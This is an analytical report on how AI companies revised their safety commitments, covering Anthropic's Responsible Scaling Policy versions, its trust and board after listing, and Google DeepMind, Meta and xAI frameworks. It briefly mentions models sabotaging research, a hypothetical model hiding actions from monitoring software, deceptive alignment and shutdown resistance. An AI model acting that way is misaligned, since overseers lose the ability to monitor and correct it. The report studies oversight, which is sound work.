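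Suppose Anthropic builds a model that speeds up research enough to cross the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could steal it. Version 2.1 required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. Without it, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying the model unless the board amended the policy or Anthropic used a clause allowing a lower standard when a rival had gone ahead unsafely. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide that the benefits justify the risk and continue. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. Version 3.1 adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

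The rewrite removed several less prominent provisions as well:

- Anthropic no longer promises to rehearse a pause in training, or to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection.
- The new thresholds for weapons cover only biological and chemical ones, whereas the old ones included nuclear and radiological weapons.
- Cyberattacks, which Anthropic had promised to keep assessing in case they needed a threshold, have no entry in the new table.
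- Anthropic used to publish a new version before it took effect, but may now do so on the same day.

Anthropic openly stated the main change in the introduction to version 3.0, where it explained why it was abandoning a unilateral approach. The details are harder to find. The changelog lists individual changes for earlier revisions, but its entry for 3.0 describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation. Anthropic's page of updates has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a readable list of the promises it removed.

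### When does AI research count as automated?

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 because models that speed up AI development could outpace its ability to assess them. It has since changed the threshold's definition in four revisions.

| Version | Anthropic treats the threshold as met when | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, lower threshold | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Human researchers |
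| 2.1, upper threshold | AI causes "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", with two years' progress in one | Average progress from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0 | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same period |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect double the rate of progress", plausibly because of AI | Progress without significant help from AI |
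| 3.4 | As in 3.1 | The same, and also the fastest sustained progress before AI helped significantly |

Anthropic removed the lower threshold at a suspicious time. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

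Yet keeping the threshold would have required little more of Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic was already publishing reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to cover sabotage in its Risk Reports. The industry recommendation on sabotage applies as soon as the danger is plausible, which could be well before a model can replace a junior researcher.

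The upper threshold depends on what it means to double progress. Anthropic measures progress as multiplication, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly factor. In the example in version 3.4, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute in one year

Two ordinary years would give:

9 × 9 = 81 times

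The rate of progress has therefore doubled if developers achieve the 81-fold increase in one year. An 18-fold increase would fall far short. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. This is why Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

Version 2.1 used the same arithmetic with real estimates. Anthropic multiplied yearly gains of 4.2 times from computing power, 2.8 times from algorithms and 3 times from improvements after training, which gave about 35 times a year. Squaring 35 to get two years' growth gives 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

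Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the historical baseline with a hypothetical one, the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic described this on its website as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy. In the policy's changelog, it acknowledges "some substantive changes", which is more accurate. Nobody can observe what progress would have been without AI, so the new baseline depends on Anthropic's estimate. The revision also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is for AI to fully replace Anthropic's researchers.

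Version 3.4 made the other route to the threshold harder to meet. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at its usual factor of 9. Each year then brings what would have taken two years without AI (3 × 3 = 9). AI has therefore doubled the rate of progress, which is enough under version 3.1 if the trend could lead to further acceleration. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also compare progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped significantly. If that rate was a factor of 9 a year, doubling it would require a factor of 81, so the company in this example would fall far short of the threshold. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to think further acceleration "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" follow.

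Anthropic gave this case as its reason for the revision. It wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown might keep doing so without progress ever accelerating. The new definition is better for that purpose. But a company that relies on AI for half its progress has to supervise a lot of research that people aren't doing themselves, even if the overall pace is steady. Version 3.4 sets no earlier research threshold for that situation, although Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one might be sensible.

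The word "expect" became important on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models and overall progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, stating that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research.

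They still expose a gap in the policy. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has been able to meet the threshold through its overall rate of progress, but the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that has itself crossed the threshold. It isn't clear whether review is required when the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

In version 3.3, Anthropic also redefined its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. To meet the old threshold, a model had to give significant help to a team making weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new one is easier to meet in one respect, because damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. But the model must also be able to replace, all the way from design to release, one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.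 This makes the threshold harder to meet for models that help a great deal with only part of the work.

### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must describe the threats, test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, state whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small because rivals' models are dangerous too.

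Under the older policy, Anthropic published summaries when it released a model, and these dealt mainly with whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards met the standard. A Risk Report is broader because it has to address the total danger. Anthropic can still change the safeguards described in a report, but the newer policy commits it to reporting the change.

Version 3.0 also gives the board and the trust a veto. Both must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Under version 2.1, the two executives made such decisions and only had to inform the board and the trust. The veto constrains Anthropic's use of the marginal-risk argument, which is the one it is most likely to need, but the executives write the report and can influence how much it relies on that argument.

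Version 3.2 further strengthened the trust's position. The trust can now demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers, whereas version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult it. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. The public may not see the result, because the trust can ask for a private review, and Anthropic doesn't have to stop even if the review is damning.

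Outside review has already produced a public disagreement. METR, the nonprofit whose ideas inspired the first RSP, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), using a private version of the report and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its research threshold by then. Anthropic hadn't reached that conclusion in August, so its policy required a review only if the trust had asked for one.

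The review appeared on 5 November, long after the decisions it examined. Under the policy, reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the executives have already approved it. Anthropic hopes to move outside review to an earlier stage and may eventually require this.

The other addition in version 3.0 is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and grades itself on them. It promises to try not to lower goals simply because it can't reach them.

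Some of the goals are demanding. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it. Another goal was merely to launch some security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April.

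Version 3.4 then narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Reports, which Version 3.0 had given to all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic now has to show them to at least 200 of these employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company was growing, and it argued that some material was too sensitive to circulate so widely.

The change matters because Anthropic relies on its staff to notice when the public version leaves out something important. If such an omission occurs in a report on a highly capable model, outside review becomes compulsory. Two hundred people are still plenty to raise an objection, but the number won't grow with the company, and the policy doesn't specify who chooses them. Staff are still better off than under version 2.1, when most employees saw only summaries and a smaller group got the minimally redacted reports. Version 3.4 also requires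 Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version.

### Was the policy ever binding?

Anthropic has described the policy in ways that are hard to reconcile. In October 2024 it wrote of "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 it calls the RSP a voluntary framework that it always intended to be a living document. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The commitment set rules for Anthropic's executives while it was in force, but no outsider could enforce it, and the board could remove it at any time after consulting the trust.

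The old promise was also weaker than Anthropic later made it sound. Version 3.0 describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to" what other developers did, but version 2.1 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act, but it could have continued developing its models.

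A promise that its maker can revoke still has value if people rely on it. Employees may join a company because of it, and rivals may copy it. Critics who feel betrayed by version 3.0 complain that Anthropic removed a rule before its most demanding part had ever applied, and this complaint doesn't depend on Anthropic having broken the rule. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin made that charge in October 2026, when he listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's departures from its principles because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

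Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, welcomed the reply and accepted that these were substantial sacrifices. He still considered the company's safety culture inadequate, though relatively strong. Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes choose restraint. They don't address the point about commitment, because a pause commitment was meant to make restraint depend less on what executives chose at the time.

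GovAI's view of version 3.0 went from negative to more positive. That shift is justified if Anthropic was unlikely to keep its earlier commitment to pause when first seriously tested. In that case, Anthropic gave up a promise it would probably have rewritten and took on reports, reviews and a veto that it can carry out now. If Anthropic would have kept the commitment, the change was for the worse, because a report can't prevent a model from being stolen.

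November's announcement makes the loss less hypothetical. Version 2.1 used a different baseline, so Anthropic might not have met the old threshold on the same day. Once it met that threshold, though, version 2.1 would have required either security against theft by states or a public decision to lower the standard or amend the policy, and version 3.4 requires neither.

Anthropic repealed the pause commitment fairly openly, which counts against calling that step hollowing. The charge fits the policy as a whole better. The policy has kept its name, and the board adopted each version by the proper procedure, but Anthropic may now scale before the safeguards are in place, except in the competitive situations it has specified.

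## Does Anthropic's trust still control its board after the share listing?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but most of its power comes from choosing directors. That power matters more now that Anthropic has public shareholders. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and it ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

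The trust still takes part in choosing four of the seven directors, but it can fill only three of those seats by itself. The founders will probably be able to block its choice for the fourth, so the trust controls a majority of the board only if they accept that director.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted an unusual board. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a corporation's directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. This pushes directors towards profit, even at a public benefit corporation. Anthropic therefore gave part of the voting power to five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

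The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that Anthropic created during a funding round in 2023. It lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At the end of 2023, they elected one of five directors. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trustees would eventually elect three.

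The trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over who oversees it. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left in January 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined that month, and Anthropic later announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was joining. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

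Anthropic also wanted stability. In November 2023, pressure from Microsoft and from staff with valuable equity forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back. During that crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it couldn't, because the trust had no power to dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, told TheWrap that she thought a similar crisis was possible at Anthropic. A board majority chosen by the trust could still dismiss a chief executive.

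The 2023 design also included a failsafe for stockholders, the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter describe. Anthropic's public account did not make clear exactly what would trigger it.

In 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. By then the board had grown to seven, and Anthropic announced that the appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority.

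### Who votes on what

Anthropic described a new structure in its prospectus, the document that a company gives investors before an IPO. There are five classes of shares, which Financial Express and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explain in similar terms:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together worth 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
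| F | The founders' company (a single share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including elections for seats outside Class T | No |
| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of them can therefore decide how 50.1 per cent of the votes go, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and public shareholders can't outvote them however many shares they buy.

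According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, the founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, so selling shares or issuing new ones won't reduce it. The same is true of the trust.

### Counting the seats

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust controls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gives it four of the seven and says that the founders effectively control the other three. Reuters, in a report carried by KSL, likewise gives the trust a majority. The most detailed count comes from the Associated Press, where Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, divides the board like this:

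| Seats | Who fills them | What the founders can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone | Nothing directly |
| 3 | Other shareholders | Decide the result with their 50.1 per cent |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal | Block a change, if they control the committee as expected |

The wording of Anthropic's prospectus reconciles these accounts. Anthropic told investors that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. "Generally" allows for an exception, and the seat that needs the committee's consent fits it. There are four Class T seats, as NPR's count implies, but the trust controls only three of them alone, and control of the fourth is better described as shared.

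The founders can refuse a nominee for the shared seat, but they can't put their own candidate there unless the trust nominates that person. The trust and the founders have three directors each, so neither can be sure of winning a board vote without the director in the shared seat.

The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board allows a founder to sit on the nominating committee, which limits that power in practice. Because of the trust's power, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have a fully independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and its president, on the committee.

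The trust controls less of the board than it would have under the 2023 plan. Three directors would have been a majority of the five planned then, but the board now has seven. The plan implied that, before the listing, the trust could fill all its seats without anyone's consent. If so, it lost its independent majority in the same year it gained one. Anthropic can still truthfully tell investors that Class T directors form a majority. The charge of legalistic hollowing is strong on this point.

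But the failsafe had made the earlier majority vulnerable too. NPR reports that under the new structure, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore stop investors from dissolving the trust. The trust is now safer from investors than it was in 2023, but more exposed to the founders.

### A dispute over a release

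Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. Late tests suggest that the model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it, and the trustees want a three-month delay. All seven founders think the model is safe enough and want to go ahead.

The trustees can't order the delay or dismiss Dario Amodei. Their veto over Risk Reports doesn't help, because the founders' case doesn't rest on marginal risk. The trustees have to act through the board, where four votes could stop the release.

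The outcome depends on which directors agree with them:

- **All four Class T directors agree.** The board can stop the release at a single meeting, perhaps within days.
- **One of the trust's own three directors sides with the founders.** The trustees can remove that director. They hold the only Class T share, so they don't have to win over other holders, and the vote itself could be quick. Finding a qualified replacement in the middle of a public fight could easily take longer than two weeks.
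- **The director in the shared seat sides with the founders.** The trustees can't remove this director without the nominating committee's consent, and a committee under the founders' control has no reason to give it. The board votes four to three for release, and the model goes out on time.

Even a new director might not vote as the trustees want, because every director has to balance shareholders' interests against the mission and the trust can't tell its appointees how to vote. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with management would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

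If the board does vote for the delay, the founders' strongest response would be to dissolve the trust. They can't dismiss its three directors, and withholding the committee's consent would only leave the director in the shared seat in place. If the Class F share counts in the shareholder vote, the founders already have the majority they need to dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the danger was founders and employees allying against the trustees, which suggests that the founders might also need the staff's support.

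Either way, one founder could stop it by refusing. A listed company would also normally have to call a shareholder vote and explain the proposal, which would probably take weeks. Much of the three-month delay might be over by then. So if the director in the shared seat sides with the trust, the trust is in a stronger position when the dispute is over a short delay than when it is over abandoning a model for good.

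The trust may well have that director. If the board hasn't changed since Anthropic described it when Narasimhan joined, the trust chose at least four of its members, and one of them presumably holds the shared seat. The founders can't remove that person on their own. The trust's control will face a harder test when the seat falls vacant.

Everyone involved would be under financial pressure. NPR puts the staff's combined equity at an estimated $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. If the delay cut the share price by a tenth, they would lose about $23 billion on paper. Each founder, with a stake of more than $20 billion, would lose over $2 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so much of that loss would fall on charities. Most of the staff have made no such pledge, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff helped force its board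 to reverse itself.

### Why the founders have so much power

Anthropic's explanation is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance and share price. It also acknowledged that the structure would make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult.

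Takeovers are a serious concern for a company with a mission. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer because a public benefit corporation may consider more than the price. A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would also still have less than half the votes.

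Dividing the founders' votes among seven people is also a safeguard. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to direct the Class F share, so even with his sister's vote he would need two more. By contrast, power at SpaceX, which listed earlier in 2026, is concentrated in Musk.

But protection from the market doesn't explain why the nominating committee has to approve one of the trust's directors. Outside investors couldn't fill that seat anyway, so the rule protects the founders from the trustees. Stability is a more convincing reason. If the trustees could freely choose four directors, they could assemble a board that would fire the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did, and the founders may reasonably have wanted to prevent that. The rule also means that the trust can't outvote the founders when a safety dispute is serious enough to divide the board, which is when an independent majority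 would be most useful.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, proposed stricter tests for such bodies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). They want overseers who make binding decisions, have secure funding and control their own membership, along with published decisions and standards that the company can't change for convenience. These tests resemble the Oversight Board's own design, but they are still reasonable. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative", and it does largely control its own membership. It falls short on binding decisions, because it can overrule management directly only in narrow cases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to meeting that test because it can halt a release.

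Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. KSL's account of the filing doesn't mention any power for the committee to halt a release.

### The stated purpose and the public benefit report

Anthropic's legal purpose hasn't changed. In 2023 its certificate of incorporation committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Toyo Keizai's *アンソロピック､公益性重視で"独特なガバナンス"の全容*, a Japanese guide to the prospectus, quotes the purpose from the certificate, and its meaning in translation is the same. According to KSL, directors must still follow this purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the Class T share. However, they only have to balance it against other interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must put the mission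 first on safety and security questions. No account of Anthropic's prospectus describes a similar rule.

In a speech at the opening bell on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised more than the certificate requires. He said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and under human control. According to NPR, he also promised not to bend to business or political pressure. This sounds much like the pause commitment that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but it sets no threshold for a pause and leaves the judgement to the company. Securities law may give investors some recourse if statements in a prospectus prove false, but the speech doesn't give the trustees a rule to apply.

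Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that people inside Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Profit is much easier to measure. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October that it planned to publish a public benefit report on its progress towards its mission. The company is also putting 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $87 billion at the first day's valuation, into a fund for public purposes. The fund does not affect who decides whether a model is safe, though it could do a great deal of good.

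The report could be more useful for judging the trust if the trustees write frankly in it about their own work. Outsiders can see which directors the trust appoints, but not whether the trustees have ever objected to a release, considered removing a director or given up a preferred candidate because the nominating committee wouldn't agree. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out more information now that Anthropic is listed, and thinks this could constrain the company as much as its formal structure does.

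### When the founders leave

The founders' special votes aren't permanent. Financial Express describes one vote for each "continuing" founder, so those who leave presumably lose their vote while the rest keep directing the full 50.1 per cent. KSL reports that once most of the founders are no longer involved and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Only about a third of the directors would then come up for election in any year, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board by buying shares.

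Ordinary shareholders would then have much more influence than now, since nobody would hold a guaranteed 50.1 per cent. The trust might also regain some independence if the founders' successors on the nominating committee were more willing to accept its choice for the shared seat. But all seven founders have stayed since they started Anthropic in 2021, and Dario Amodei is 43. Anthropic will probably make many of its most important safety decisions while the founders still control the Class F share.

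## Did Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI revise their commitments in the same direction?

OpenAI and Anthropic built unusual structures to protect their missions, and both still loosened their rules on pausing. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are useful comparisons because their structures differ. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares, and xAI spent only about a year as a public benefit corporation. If they all revised their commitments in the same way at about the same time, industry-wide pressures would explain the changes better than the choices of any one company's leaders.

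Google loosened its rule on pausing a year before Anthropic dropped its own. It also expanded its commitments to cover new risks and added stronger safeguards. Meta's and xAI's revisions fit this pattern less well.

### Google's rule on pausing

Google published version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and "early warning" tests are supposed to show when a model is nearing one. The table shows what Google planned to do if a model came close before safeguards were ready.

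| Version | Date | Google's plan | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | It "would put on hold further deployment or development", or use other protocols to the same end | |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | Looser |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | No mention of a hold; Google can accept the risk if, "for example", the model meets certain criteria | Looser |
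| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Similar criteria, without "for example" | Slightly tighter |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* let Google run more precise tests instead of stopping, but either way Google had to ensure that no model crossed a threshold without appropriate security. Version 3.0 (2025) allows development to continue past a threshold with less than the recommended security if Google judges its existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what rivals use.

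The rules on release, by contrast, became stricter. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required an approved safety case before the general release of any model that reached a threshold. In 2024, Google had required this at only some of its levels of protection. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that all critical capabilities deserved such a thorough process. Version 3.0 extended the rule to every release outside the company, although version 3.1 allows a lighter check for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

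Google's original rule on pausing development may never have been in force. Google aimed to implement version 1.0 of its framework "by early 2025" and replaced it on 4 February 2025. OpenAI likewise rewrote its release rule shortly before it was likely to matter. The charge of legalistic hollowing has some support, because Google's framework kept its name while Google gained freedom over development. But the charge holds only if Google would have honoured a rule it had barely begun to apply.

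### Thresholds, security and new risks

Many of Google's other revisions are easier to classify. The last three rows come from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Date | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google aims to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | It intends to test "regularly" | Looser |
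| February 2025 | Biological thresholds cover help for amateurs and for experts making new threats | One CBRN threshold covers help for "a low-resourced actor" | Mixed |
| September 2025 | Cyber threshold requires cutting attackers' costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | "Sufficient uplift" to cause additional severe harm | Unclear |
| September 2025 | Google names three councils that might approve its response to a warning | An "appropriate governance function" decides | Looser |
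| September 2025 | Safety cases for AI research models cover general release | They also cover large-scale use inside Google | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Google will update the framework at least once a year | It will review the framework at least once a year | Looser |
| April 2026 | Google prepares its plans in advance | It still promises plans, but may choose specific safeguards "when a T/CCL is reached" | Looser |
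| April 2026 | Security level 2 for CBRN, cyber and manipulation | Level 2+, with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals | Tighter |

The security levels follow RAND's five-level scale. In 2024 Google had listed possible protections without assigning them to thresholds, so the recommendations of February 2025 made the framework more specific. But they weren't very demanding, since Google recommended level 2 for cyber and CBRN models, while the first step above its ordinary security in the 2024 list had been roughly level 3. Google argued that amateurs were unlikely to steal a model and that stricter security would slow innovation. Level 2+ closes part of the gap between levels 2 and 3.

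Google's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on a verb. In 2024 it covered a model that "could significantly accelerate AI research", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 Google changed the example to doubling the pace of AI progress overall. That looks like a lower threshold, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose, as in Anthropic's illustration, that computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year. If algorithms make three years' progress in one, the total gain is:

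3 × 3³ = 81 times

Doubling the overall pace produces the same 81-fold gain, so on those assumptions Google had changed the number without changing the threshold. In a more significant revision in September, Google removed the figure and changed "can or has been used to accelerate AI development" to "has been used". A model that could double the pace of research but hasn't yet done so no longer meets the definition. Google's early-warning system should still flag such a model, but the trigger now comes later. Google argues that its own research progress is good evidence because outsiders are unlikely to work harder than it does at automating research. Anthropic, by contrast, can treat its research threshold as met when it expects an acceleration, as it did in November 2026.

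Google also changed how it handles models that resist human control. Version 1.0 had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Google removed it in February 2025, explaining in a footnote that a new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the serious risk. Google uses "deceptive alignment" to mean an AI system deliberately undermining people's control over it. The new section had two thresholds, and Google proposed to monitor the written reasoning of models that reached the first.

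In September, Google announced that it was expanding its safety framework to cover models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down, and Axios focused on this change in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). But Google labelled the framework's section on misalignment "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. The new rule on internal use of research models was the firmer protection.

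Version 3.1 gave the first of the two control thresholds more force. Google kept its definition almost word for word but reclassified the threshold as a Tracked Capability Level, a new category for "significant" rather than "severe" harm. Once a model reaches it, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. Google removed the second threshold, which covered models whose intentions can't be reliably detected through monitoring. It had never specified safeguards for that threshold.

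In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member judged the revision an improvement overall, but called the new control threshold "notably vague" and the governance section thin. Both criticisms are fair. On governance, Google writes that it has assigned responsibilities and created escalation procedures, but doesn't identify who can block a release.

In October, Google DeepMind applied these definitions to a model in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, the model was approaching the company's cyber, CBRN and control thresholds. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

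### The weapons and surveillance pledge

On 4 February 2025, the day it published version 2.0, Google removed a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI Principles. The list dated from 2018 and ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm or violate international law and human rights.

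James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security. Google kept a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

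Google clearly loosened its commitments when it replaced bans on types of product with a promise of appropriate oversight, because a ban is much easier to check. Google deleted the heading together with the bans, so this wasn't legalistic hollowing. The change concerned which customers and uses Google would accept, so it shouldn't count as further evidence about the safety framework.

### Meta and xAI

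Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't mitigate, and not to release one that posed a high risk. A risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the framework that December, so Meta had kept its written promise to stop in place for most of a year in which Google and OpenAI were rewriting theirs.

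Meta's clearer change was in its attitude to open release, the publishing of a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify it. In July 2024 Zuckerberg called open source AI "the path forward". A year later, in a letter on superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The direction of that change is unclear, because Meta can't recall weights once it has published them, so caution may reduce misuse, but closed models also give outside researchers less to examine and leave more power with Meta.

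xAI's first change was to its legal status. The company registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in March 2023 and had dropped that status by 9 May 2024. The public learned of this from a CNBC report, based on state records, in August 2025. During the 15 months before that report, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. xAI's change was a repeal because the company gave up both the label and the duty that came with it, but it was hardly made openly.

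xAI's safety framework moved the other way, at least on paper. A February 2025 draft covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, and published the final version in August. That version set numerical limits for release, including a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

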